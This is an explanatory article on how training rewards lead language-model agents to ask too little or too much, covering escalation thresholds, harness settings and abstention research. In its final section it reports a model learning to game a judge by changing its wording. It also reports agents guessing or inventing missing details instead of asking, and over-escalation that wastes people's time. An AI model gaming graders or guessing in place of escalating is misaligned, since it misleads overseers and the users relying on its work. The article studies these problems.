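# Training incentives that make language-model agents ask too little or too much

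## What escalation is and how agents are trained

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Its instructions rarely cover everything the task requires, and sometimes the task calls for an action the agent may not be authorized to take. In either case, the agent can decide for itself or escalate, which means passing the question or decision to a person. How often it escalates depends largely on what its training rewarded. Training can produce an agent that guesses when it should ask, or one that interrupts people over things it could settle itself.

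Suppose an agent is told to build a daily sales report, but not which time zone defines a business day. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses this case to introduce the problem of agents that share one busy person. If the company sells on both coasts of the United States, a sale at 11 p.m. in Los Angeles happens at 2 a.m. the next day in New York, so two reports from the same records can put it on different days. Both will run without an error message and look right.

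The agent can guess, perhaps by using the database's time zone. It can look for the answer, for example in an earlier report or an old email, though the search takes time and may turn up nothing. It can ask the person who set the task, or it can stop and return the task unfinished. In Wang and colleagues' model, while the answer is missing, the agent can work on whatever does not depend on it (here, the database connection or the layout of the table). It can also send its question early, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

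### Questions, approvals and handovers

In the sales report example, the agent lacks a piece of information, so it sends the person a clarifying question. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding and database agents, distinguishes missing values, such as the time zone in the sales report, from ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. "Countries in the Middle East" is ambiguous because different people include different countries. A request for statistics on northern California schools that then names schools in the south contradicts itself. A clarifying question can be short. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for exchanges between agents and people, gives an example in which a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The support agent sends a question with a set of possible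 answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time.

An agent makes an approval request when it has the information it needs to act but lacks permission. Once the sales report is ready, for example, the agent might try to overwrite last year's figures in a shared database or email the report to the whole company. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude agents, the two kinds of request arise differently. To ask a clarifying question, Claude calls a special tool and writes both the question and the answer options. An approval request arises when Claude tries to use some other tool, say to delete a file, and no existing rule allows it. The surrounding software then halts the action and asks the user, who can allow it, change it or refuse it with a reason that Claude sees.

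In a handover, the agent passes the work itself to a person. For example, it may have tried five ways of matching sales records to bank statements and failed each time, and neither an answer nor permission would help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three conditions that can trigger a handover: the agent has stopped making progress, is too uncertain, or has reached the edge of its abilities. The person should then receive the original goal word for word, an account of what the agent did and what failed, the reason for stopping, and a saved state from which work can resume. The agent can add its best guess at the next step if it labels the guess as a suggestion.

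Real cases do not always fit under one heading. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, includes credentials, conflicts between policies and physical manipulations among the things that agents bring to people. A missing password, for example, is a gap in both information and permission. The distinction is still useful because an agent that asks sensible questions about time zones may delete a file without asking.

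### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent under-escalates when it acts alone although asking would have been worthwhile, and over-escalates when it asks a question whose answer was not worth the person's time. Both definitions depend on the burden of asking, which Wang and colleagues divide into the interruption when a question arrives, the time the person spends answering, and the delay while the task waits. The other side of the comparison is the damage a wrong guess would do, weighted by how likely the guess is to be wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) turns this comparison into an escalation threshold, and the agent should ask when its probability of being right is below that threshold.

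The same question can therefore be sensible in one company and a nuisance in another. If three years of earlier reports all close the day at midnight Pacific time, an agent that could read them but still asks which time zone to use is over-escalating. If no earlier report exists and the company will pay commissions from the figures, an agent that picks a time zone without asking is under-escalating. This is true even if it picks the right one, because the decision should be judged by what the agent could have known at the time. For the same reason, a question can be worth asking even if the answer confirms what the agent had assumed.

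Elfeki and colleagues use the term "selective escalation" for an agent's ability to recognize, in the middle of a task, that it can't fill a gap in its knowledge by exploring or inferring further, and then to ask someone who knows more.

### The harness

How often an agent asks depends on its harness as well as its model. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, standing instructions and permission settings. Changing the harness can change what the system does even when the model stays the same. Zhu and Cai count four parts in any working system: the model, the harness, the environment in which actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates the task.

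Some harness settings directly affect escalation. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one setting determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. A separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a user can set that policy to "never" or send eligible requests to a reviewing model instead of answering them.

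Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that stops for permission before most file edits, shell commands and network access. It also has an auto mode, now the default for most interactive sessions, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Helper agents that Claude starts for part of a job can't ask the user these questions because they lack the question tool. An agent may therefore ask little because of a setting rather than anything the model learned.

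### Three ways of training a model

Developers first train a model to predict text from a large corpus. This gives the model knowledge but no settled way of behaving when given a task. It learns how to behave in later training, and three kinds of that training are relevant here.

The simplest training method is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to reproduce transcripts of good work. People can write these transcripts, or developers can reuse a model's successful attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that a single good transcript is enough for this kind of training. The model probably also picks up from the transcripts when to ask questions. If the agent in a transcript chooses a time zone without asking, for example, the model may learn to do the same.

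Preference training starts from choices between responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard recipe. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people rank or compare them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer, and adjust the original model so that its responses score well. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, the adjustment maximizes the average of

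r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets how heavily the training penalizes drift away from the model's earlier behavior. A judge model can replace the people, which is cheaper but may import the judge's biases. What an agent learns about asking at this stage depends on what the raters do when they see a question next to a confident answer.

Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards trains a model using a check on the finished task instead of a choice between responses. The model receives a prompt and a set of actions it can take, then attempts the task. A grader, often an automated test, gives the attempt an outcome reward, which is a score that depends only on whether the finished task passes the check.

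In a widely used family of methods, the model attempts the same task many times and training compares the attempts. Suppose it tries the sales report 16 times, and the grader checks each total against an answer key in Pacific time. Four attempts match and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above it and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. The update makes the steps of passing attempts more likely and those of failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. Some versions also divide the differences by the spread of the scores. If all 16 attempts had scored the same, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. The update treats a passing attempt that found the time zone in an old record the same as one that guessed it.

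Each training step for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a pair of models for agent work, used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in total. An attempt ran to more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Not every agent goes through all three kinds of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference training for agent work because a program that checks the answer is a better guide than preferences. Xiaomi went from a short stage of imitation to reinforcement learning, though its grader also compares attempts that pass the same tests and favors the better ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used simple rules and test cases for tasks that were easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the usual reward model with a language model that judged each attempt against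 a written rubric. When training mixes methods like this, an agent's readiness to ask may come from a unit test or from one line in a rubric, and an outsider will usually have trouble telling which.

### Training with and without a user

A question can help an agent during training only if something answers it, and in many training tasks nothing does. Barber and Denain describe the usual task as an instruction and a grader. Their interviewees mentioned growing interest in training on longer exchanges between agent and user, which suggests that this was not yet the norm. Xiaomi's environments for office work typically contain a workspace and a set of software tools.

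Xiaomi's coding tasks also leave little to ask about. To make grading fair, the company compares each task description with its tests and revises or removes any test that enforces a requirement missing from the description. This screening would probably close the gap in the sales report, because either the description would specify the time zone or the test would no longer depend on it.

The harness used in training can also differ from the one used in deployment. Xiaomi trained in minimal harnesses, which contain little beyond a system prompt, tools and a way of managing the model's context, rather than in production harnesses such as Codex. One reason was that a model tends to ignore requirements that the reward does not measure, and the reward for completing the task does not cover a production harness's safeguards and standing instructions.

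Developers give an agent someone to ask by using a simulated user, a model that plays the person. As *MIMESIS* (2026) describes it, the simulator takes in the task's background and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message. Agent and simulator alternate until the task ends or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Training scores the whole exchange by how well the agent did the task, and updates only the agent. *UserRL* (2025) provides a set of training environments that work this way, each for a different skill in dealing with users. In a version of the sales report task, the simulator's background material would include the time the business day ends, midnight Pacific. The agent could ask for this and use the reply to build the report. Otherwise, it would have to find another way or guess.

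Simulated users tend to be better informed than real ones. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) observes that tests of tool-using agents usually pair the agent with a simulated user that knows the full task. A real sales manager may not know how the old report closed the day, or may reply "the normal way". An agent trained with a simulator that always has the answer could therefore learn to overestimate how often real users can answer its questions.

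### What each error costs

Under-escalation is hard to notice. A daily sales report that uses the wrong time zone still looks finished, and an agent that acts on a mistaken assumption can repeat the mistake in every task where the assumption applies. Over-escalation uses up the time that the person hoped to save by delegating. Elfeki and colleagues remark that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, and each needless question also delays others that wait for the same person. Approval requests cause a similar problem. Claude Code's earlier default was to ask before every file edit and shell command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. People can also get used to frequent requests and, as Zhu and Cai warn, begin to approve whatever the agent asks for.

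## When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a sales report with the wrong time zone costs the company 10 units, a question to the manager costs 1, and the agent's guess is right 70% of the time. Guessing then costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average. If the manager always gives the right answer, asking costs only 1, so the agent should ask.

### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a general rule from this comparison. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, c_l the cost of a question and c_w the cost of a wrong action, and suppose a right action costs nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × c_w on average and asking costs c_l, so asking is cheaper when

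c_l < (1 − p) × c_w.

Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. For the sales report it is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, and a guess that is right 70% of the time falls well short. At exactly 90%, guessing and asking are equally good.

An agent should ask when its confidence is below a threshold that depends only on how many times worse an error is than a question. The threshold is 50% if an error is twice as bad, 75% if it is four times as bad, and 98% if it is fifty times as bad. An agent that always asked when it was less than 80% sure would therefore ask too often about the color of a chart and too rarely about figures that determine commissions.

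The rule assumes that all wrong actions are equally bad and that the person is always right. If the person may be wrong, the threshold is lower, because asking also risks an error. The rule also assumes that both costs are known and fixed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list this last assumption among their limitations, and it is probably the hardest to meet in practice, since a manager who delegates a report rarely says how much harm a mistake in it would do.

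The agent doesn't know p either and has only an estimate. If that estimate is too high by an amount μ, the agent asks when p + μ is below the threshold, which is the same as asking when p is below the threshold minus μ. Suppose the agent that prepares the sales report is overconfident by 25 percentage points. It believes its guess is 95% likely to be right when the true chance is 70%, so it sends the report without asking, at an average cost of 3 instead of the 1 that a question would cost. It behaves as if the threshold were 65%, so it wrongly acts alone whenever its true chance of being right is between 65% and 90%.

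An underconfident agent asks too often. If it underestimates its accuracy by 5 percentage points, it behaves as if the threshold were 95%. It will ask even when its guess has a 92% chance of being right, giving up 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.8.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the average cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Overconfidence can waste more, because acting on a guess that is almost certainly wrong wastes nearly 9, while a needless question wastes at most its own cost of 1. Overconfidence also seems to be more common, since about two thirds of the self-estimates they measured in eight language models were too high.

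### What an answer is worth

An agent can be very unsure about something that makes no difference to its work. If all the company's stores close by 6 p.m. Pacific time, no sale happens between midnight in New York and midnight in Los Angeles, so both time zones produce the same daily totals. The agent may have no idea which time zone the manager prefers, but it would write the same report either way. The threshold rule gives the right result here only if "being right" means being right about the report, not the time zone.

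Decision theorists handle such cases by calculating the value of information, which is the average loss from acting without an answer minus the average loss from acting with one. In the original example, the answer cuts the average loss from 3 to 0, so it is worth 3, and the agent should ask because asking adds a loss of only 1. If the manager's reply were vague and left the agent 85% sure, the average loss would fall to 1.5, so the reply would be worth 1.5 and still justify asking. In the example of the early-closing stores, the answer is worth nothing.

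Wang and colleagues point to two studies that apply this idea to language-model agents. Suri and colleagues (2026) calculate the value of asking about a tool call's parameters, and distinguish doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the model's own predictions. This distinction is useful because a user can usually settle only the first kind. Gulati and colleagues (2026) find that the value of a clarification depends on what information is missing and how far the task has progressed. For example, an answer about the time zone will save more work if it arrives before the agent has built the report.

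The calculation cannot give an agent permission to act. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, treats staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as options in a single decision, but only includes actions the agent has authority to take. In its formal model, a separate record of permissions changes only when the system verifies that the user has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it. A 95% chance that the manager would agree to having the report emailed to the whole company is therefore not permission to send it.

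Searching before asking can lower the average cost of getting an answer. Suppose asking has a cost of 1, while looking through old reports has a cost of 0.2 and an even chance of turning up the time zone. If the agent searches first and asks only if the search fails, the average cost is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, compared with 1 for asking at once. In general, a search is worth making if its cost is less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost that success would avoid.

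That chance falls with every failure, because each one makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. If the answer is in the records with probability r, and each search finds an answer that is there with probability s, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

r × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − s)^k).

With r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds drops to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 2% after five.

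Wang and colleagues use these values to work out how long an agent should search when it has nothing else to do. They set the cost of a search at 0.1, the cost of the person's answering time at 1 and the cost of each period of delay at 1, and they assume the person is available half the time. If the interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. It should ask after one failed search if the interruption costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. Once it has asked, it should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, until five searches have failed, because finding the answer would still save the person's time and the rest of the wait.

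### Several agents and one person

When several agents work for the same person, the cost of a question depends on what else is waiting, so it is no longer the fixed number assumed so far. Wang and colleagues published a model of this situation in October 2026. Each task has its own agent and one missing requirement. In each period, an agent can make one search or complete one unit of other work. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. A central controller decides what each agent does and which question the person answers, and tries to minimize the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

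An agent that still has other work to do may do better to ask early than to search first. Suppose the records contain the answer half the time, a single search settles whether they do, and the person is available half the time. A search costs 0.1, and an interruption, an answer and a period of delay cost 1 each. If only the missing requirement remains, the average cost is 3.1 for searching first and 3.3 for asking first. If the agent also has one unit of other work, the average cost is 3.60 for searching first and 3.55 for asking first.

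The order reverses because the agent can work while it waits for a reply but not while it searches. An agent that still has to lay out the sales table should therefore ask about the time zone and then get on with the table. If the table is finished, it should look in the old reports first. In this example, the extra work raises the chance, from 50% to 75%, that the person has to answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that how rarely an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

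The model also has implications for the order in which the person should answer. An obvious method is to give each question a score based on its own task, such as its urgency, and answer the question with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score gives the best order in every case. Their counterexample has three tasks, which can be pictured as follows:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
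|---|---|---|
| Sales report | 4 | 75% |
| Supplier comparison | 1 | 10% |
| Online checkout | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, and searches and questions cost very little. If only the sales report and the supplier comparison are waiting, the person should answer the question about the sales report first, because the report is urgent and delaying the supplier comparison adds little cost. The total cost is 6.10 in this order and 6.135 in the opposite order.

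When the checkout is added, the person should answer the supplier question first, for a total of 7.36 compared with 7.65. Starting with the sales report would probably leave two questions in the queue, since a search rarely helps the supplier comparison and never helps the checkout. If the person starts with the supplier comparison, the sales agent can search in the meantime. That search succeeds three times out of four, and when it does, the person can go directly to the checkout. No score computed from each task separately could produce both orders, because the report and the supplier comparison have switched places without either task changing.

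An exact solution becomes impractical as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the person. Subtracting the two tasks' separate costs from the cost of the pair gives the added cost of sharing the person's attention. The controller sums these added costs to estimate each decision's future cost.

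The test of the policy used 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. The cases varied in the amount of other work, the person's availability, the chance of finding answers in the records and the cost of searching. The table shows how far each policy's cost exceeded the lowest possible cost.

| Policy | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
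| Same method without the prices for shared attention | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from weighing each task's costs of searching, asking and waiting. Coordinating between tasks saves only another 1.1% on average in these small cases, but in simulations of larger groups that saving grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks. The policy of always asking the most urgent question had a cost 6.3% above the minimum when the person was always available, and 60.1% above it when the person was available a quarter of the time.

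In a case study, language-model agents had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver by a deadline the buyer had not stated. They could ask the buyer, played by a script, or run a search that returned six documents, most or all of them decoys such as outdated drafts. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly and never mistook a decoy for the real deadline. Coordination through prices helped noticeably only when the buyer was rarely available and searches had a high cost. In those conditions, it cut total costs by an average of 11.2% compared with the same method without the prices, though the saving varied widely across the ten groups of tasks. The agents asked 3.0 questions per group of four tasks instead of 4.0, and searched more.

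In the case study, the controller chose when to ask, so the study is no evidence that language-model agents can make this choice well themselves. Wang and colleagues' model also leaves out guessing, since every task waits until someone or something supplies the right answer. They name this as a limitation and suggest adding an option to proceed on a guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong.

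Adding the price of attention to c_l in the threshold rule is a rough way to bring guessing back in. Suppose two agents have finished everything else and only the person can answer their questions. The price is the average wait for the person multiplied by the smaller of the two agents' delay costs. If the person is available half the time, the average wait is two periods, so with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period the price is 1 × 2 = 2. Adding this to the original cost of 1 raises the cost of a question about the sales report to 3 and lowers the threshold from 90% to 70%. The agent's guess is right 70% of the time, so asking no longer has any advantage.

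### The targets developers set

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The early 2025 version, as quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included the default "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask "as appropriate". This is close to the value-of-information test, since a question matters only if a different assumption would lead to a different action. But "as appropriate" doesn't set a threshold, so two people could accept the instruction and still disagree about whether an agent that is 85% sure should ask.

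For agents, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* emphasizes getting on with the task, with the model filling in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. Controlling those effects reduces the harm from a wrong action, so fewer questions are worth asking. Stating assumptions can do the same. Suppose the agent writes "days close at midnight Pacific" at the top of the sales report, so the manager can correct it before anyone pays commissions. If this reduces the harm from an error from 10 to 3, the threshold drops to 67%, and the agent can go ahead with its 70% guess. The reduction depends on whether the manager reads the note.

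OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", as guidance on using conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. An agent that remembers how the manager closed the day in an earlier report may not need to ask. Using memory this way is another case of the search option, with a risk that Wang and colleagues leave out of their model. A remembered answer can be out of date, and an agent that trusts it too much will be overconfident.

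*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Its main criticism is that several considerations already settle the answer in many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. Examples about when an agent should ask a question would have the same problem. If asking takes seconds and a mistake would destroy a database, the agent should ask under almost any threshold for how certain it must be to act alone. Only cases near the threshold would show how much certainty OpenAI expects.

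Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that it uses to train Claude. Anthropic says that the document directly shapes Claude's behavior, and that thoroughly explaining its intentions and reasons makes good values more likely to develop. It also warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI similarly says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

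## How training rewards teach agents to guess

OpenAI and Anthropic have written guidance on when a model should ask. Training rewards also set an escalation threshold, even if nobody chose it, and that threshold can be far from the one a company would want.

### Guessing for an outcome reward

Suppose the sales report is a training task with no simulated user. The grader gives 1 to a report that matches the answer key and 0 to everything else, and the agent's guess about the time zone is right 70% of the time. An agent that guesses scores 0.7 on average, while one that stops to ask gets no reply, produces no report and scores 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right would average 0.05, so guessing scores higher on average than asking whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

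The company's threshold was 90%, because a wrong report cost ten times as much as a question. The outcome reward gives a wrong report and a question the same score, so c_l equals c_w and the threshold, 1 − c_l/c_w, is zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If a grader gives only 1 or 0 and always gives 0 to answers such as "I don't know", declining is never the model's best response, whatever it believes about the right answer. Such a grader also gives 0 to requests for clarification.

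Reinforcement learning changes the model's behavior according to the difference in average reward. If the model attempts the task eight times, guessing correctly five times, guessing wrongly twice and asking once, its average score is 5/8, or 0.625.

| Attempts | Score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Five right guesses | 1 | +0.375 each |
| Two wrong guesses | 0 | −0.625 each |
| One question | 0 | −0.625 |

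The update makes the five right guesses more likely, and the two wrong guesses and the one question less likely. Each right guess contributes 0.375 and each wrong guess contributes −0.625, so guessing gains 5 × 0.375 − 2 × 0.625 = 0.625 overall. The question also contributes −0.625, so the agent will be less likely to ask the next time it attempts the task.

A group in which every guess fails doesn't teach the model to ask either, since the model learns nothing when all attempts score the same. In this task, the reward can reduce how often the model asks or leave it unchanged, but never increase it.

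Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out how strong this effect is on average, for the version of the method that doesn't divide by the spread of the scores. When a model chooses between two kinds of response, the push toward the better-paid kind is

(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (difference in average reward),

where n is the number of attempts in a group and h is the chance that an attempt is of the first kind. With eight attempts, a one-in-eight chance of asking and a difference of 0.7, the push against asking is 0.54. Once the agent asks in only 1% of attempts, the push is 0.05, since few groups still contain a question to compare with a guess. Asking therefore declines quickly while it is common and slowly once it is rare.

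Xiaomi's screening removes tests that enforce unstated requirements, which makes the grading fairer but leaves the incentive to guess in place. If the task description always contains what the agent needs, asking a question is unnecessary and still earns 0. The agent never sees a task where it should ask, so it gets no practice in telling a complete description from an incomplete one.

### Behavior the model rarely tries

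A developer could add a simulated user that supplies the time zone, so that an agent that asks earns nearly 1 while one that guesses earns 0.7 on average. Asking would then earn a higher reward, but training can reinforce it only in attempts where the model asks, which researchers call the exploration problem. If the model asks in 1% of attempts, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain a question, and if it asks in 0.1%, only 0.8% do. In all the other groups, the update compares lucky guesses with unlucky ones.

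The AI company Reflection gives a formula for it in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company trained Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agent work. Let π be the share of attempts that show some behavior, and g its advantage in reward over the alternatives, measured in units of the spread of scores within a group. The log-odds of the behavior then grow at a rate proportional to

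g × π × (1 − π).

During reinforcement learning, a behavior with no advantage stays as common as it was at the start, while one with an advantage becomes more common, but very slowly if it starts out rare. If the advantage is constant, the formula implies that a behavior found in 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one found in 10%. Reflection fitted a single constant on one training run and used a companion formula to predict how much reward the model would gain in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the starting model's best result in several tries.

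Even behavior that the model does try can disappear during training if it earns little reward at first. An agent's early questions may be vague and get useless replies, so guessing earns more, even though better questions would have earned more than guessing. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this kind of competition between behaviors with logic puzzles, in which a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. When the conclusion did not follow, the model could falsely claim that it did and collect a fixed reward. It could instead say that the conclusion did not follow and list everything that did, for a larger reward if a checker accepted the list.

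In four runs, the average reward for the honest answer started at 95% of the reward for the false claim. The models at first made the false claim more often, then became more honest as their lists improved, and by the end they answered honestly in 68% to 85% of these puzzles. In four control runs, the honest answer was rewarded at random, at the model's initial success rate, so better lists did not increase the reward, and honesty collapsed in all four.

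On harder puzzles, where honest answers initially earned 92% as much reward, none of three runs recovered within 160 steps. Three other runs started with generous rewards for honest answers, then cut them to the same level once the lists had improved. These runs stayed at least 67% honest. By analogy, an agent might need generous rewards for asking until it asks good questions. The experiments used small models and had no user, so they support the mechanism more than any particular reward schedule for agents.

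### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers also choose training data, methods and finished models by their scores on benchmarks, which usually give a lucky guess the same credit as a checked answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which coding agents repair faults in real software and a repair counts if it passes the tests. An agent that correctly guesses what the maintainers wanted scores the same as one that found out.

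Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how accuracy scores can favor a less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than its later GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

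In one test, four leading models of late 2025 each answered 4,326 questions twice and declined whenever their two answers disagreed. This simple safeguard reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer that ranked methods by accuracy would have rejected it.

More recent models still guess often. The report on *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic and English models, compares how models respond to factual questions they fail to answer correctly. Most of the other open models and two of the three frontier models guessed on almost all of these questions. The Jais models usually declined to answer, so guessing is not inevitable for language models.

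### What reinforcement learning does to "I don't know"

Declining to answer is the best-measured parallel to asking a clarifying question. Both require the model to notice that it lacks information, and a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else scores "I don't know" and "Which time zone?" as 0. The parallel is imperfect because an agent that asks can go on to finish the task, and because a user can't supply every fact a model lacks. The two are most alike when a question omits a detail only the user knows.

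Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of outcome rewards by training four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. In some cases, the training cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Afterwards, the models declined between 0% and 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems.

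Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for instance by deleting a necessary number, and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. After this training, three of the four models declined 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest model declined only 4%. It may have declined too rarely during training for the reward to change its behavior, or it may have been unable to recognize that information was missing.

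Along with this improvement, accuracy on a set of competition problems that had answers fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. One model also went from declining 9% of unanswerable factual questions to declining 99%. It may have learned a general skill, or it may have started declining factual questions it knew the answers to. The comparison didn't test for this, because all its answerable questions were mathematical.

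*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the question includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Asking for the weight counted as abstaining. Two models tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing detail and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

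That comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating worked solutions. Tülu 3 provides a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. Training as a whole improved abstention on some kinds of question but did little for questions that lacked context.

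Training can also reduce the accuracy of the confidence estimate that an agent would compare with its threshold. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned internally to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's graphs from before and after reinforcement learning, and note that later training can break this match. An agent could then guess too often both because its reward sets the threshold too low and because it overestimates its chance of being right.

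### How Reflection trained Beam to decline

If a zero for "I don't know" causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to give it partial credit. Reflection gave a reward of 1 for a right answer to a factual question, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so the model does better by answering when p is above 0.5 and declining when it is below.

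According to Kalai and colleagues, a reward of t for declining sets the threshold at t. The sales report's threshold is 90%, so the reward for declining would have to be 0.9. In the group of eight attempts, the attempt that didn't guess would still score 0.19 below the average with a reward of 0.5, but 0.16 above it with a reward of 0.9. Because no single reward suits both a question about a chart color and one about a commission payment, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can learn to adjust to the stakes.

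Beam rarely declined to answer before this training, so a changed reward had little to reinforce and was not enough on its own. Reflection first had the model imitate a small set of examples, in which two thirds declined and one third answered correctly. The examples had to match what Beam knew, since an example that declined a question it could answer would have taught it to withhold knowledge.

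To find suitable questions, Reflection repeatedly sampled answers from an earlier version of Beam that had already been through similar training. If that version mostly declined a question and never answered it correctly, the question could supply an example of declining. If it mostly answered correctly and never gave a wrong answer, the question could supply an example of answering. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a small model to decline and explain what information is missing, also begins with imitation, using a roughly even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

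Reflection chose questions for reinforcement learning with the exploration problem in mind. It scored 16 attempts at each candidate question and discarded the question if all 16 earned the same reward. Among the harder questions, it kept only those that the model had declined at least once. The remaining questions were spread evenly across five levels of difficulty and made up about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks.

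As training went on, the model gave fewer confident wrong answers, while its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed about the same. The clearest change was in how often it declined a test question at low reasoning effort but answered it wrongly at high effort, a setting that makes it reason for longer before answering. This happened with 41% of the questions it declined at low effort before reinforcement learning, and 12% afterwards. The change matters for agents because long tasks give them many chances to reason their way from a doubt to an assumption.

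*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the same problem by rewarding a model for ending its reasoning once it detects that information is missing. This shortened the average reasoning on unanswerable questions from 1,261 to 591 tokens, and the model guessed less.

Reflection had earlier tried a scale with five levels: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, declining, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A judge model inferred confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this by changing its wording. Reflection went back to three levels and told the judge to count a hedged answer as declining. If a judge gave extra credit for phrases like "I assumed Pacific time, but please check", an agent could learn to exploit that in the same way.

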